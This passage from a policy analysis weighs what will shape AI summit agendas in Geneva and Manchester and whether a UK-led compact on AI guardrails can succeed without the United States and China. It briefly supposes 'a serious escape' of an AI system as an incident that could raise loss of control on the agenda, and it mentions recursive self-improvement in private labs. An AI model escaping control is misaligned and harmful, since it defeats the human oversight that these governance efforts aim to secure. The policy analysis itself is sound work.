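| The host's view | Loss of control gets little time unless the Swiss government becomes more worried | Loss of control stays near the top as long as the prime minister is worried |
| Economic interests | Prosperity, and AI that businesses can trust | Standards that create work for British testers, with nothing that deters investors |
| Including more countries | Access and training for developing countries | "AI for good" gets more attention than the other three guardrails |
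| American politics | Voluntary measures, and little about global rules | The United States has the parts on independent checks weakened |
| Incidents | A serious escape in the spring puts loss of control on the agenda | A quiet year moves the subject down the agenda |
| A theme of its own | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | Human control, in contrast to the American G20 |

Some of these predictions are too similar to tell the explanations apart. If the Geneva summit focused mostly on trustworthy AI for business, the host's view, economic interests and the official theme would explain that equally well. A serious incident in April or May would be more informative. If the Swiss government responded by adding loss of control to the programme but showed no other sign of concern, such as new spending or a law, that would suggest incidents affect the agenda more than the host's view does.

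The clearest test for Manchester would be another change of prime minister, which is plausible because Britain has had three since July 2024. If a successor who cared less about loss of control dropped it from the agenda, the host's view would be the best explanation. If the successor kept it, the institute and Britain's reputation for AI safety would probably explain more of the agenda.

Burnham has admitted that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit, and Kingdon's theory suggests that public attention may fade before then if the year is quiet. A crisis might instead help Britain. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that one could lead to lasting international rules if governments have already drafted treaties and agreed "red lines". In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) thinks that Burnham's timetable could change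 dramatically, as his views did in his first four months.

### Can a compact work without the United States and China?

Preparing standards won't be enough if the countries with the most powerful AI reject them. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs both the United States and China to take part. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A compact without them would cover roughly the remaining 10%. Burnham accepts that finding a system acceptable to both won't be easy.

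The United States is the bigger obstacle. Its government rejects global governance of AI, and if it again asked American companies to keep new models from British testers, the guardrail on independent verification would have little effect. China is friendlier to international oversight, but it might see little reason to help Britain create a competitor to its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed in July to set up in Shanghai.

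One alternative is a "coalition of the willing", as Enikos calls it. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that other middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate. Together they could share incident reports, test open-weight models, and set common conditions for selling AI in their markets. American companies might accept some of these measures even if their government did not, since OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Paris declaration in November. But such a group could not inspect a model that a company used only in its own laboratory in California, where recursive self-improvement would probably begin.

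The other option is a compact weak enough for everyone to sign. The United States and China both agreed to the New Delhi Declaration and the G20 ministers' statement of September 2026, neither of which limits what a developer may build. Britain will have to decide whether it wants American and Chinese signatures more than checks that companies cannot refuse. The standards it publishes before the Miami meeting should give the first indication of its choice. If they let developers decide whether to admit outside testers, the United States might well sign.
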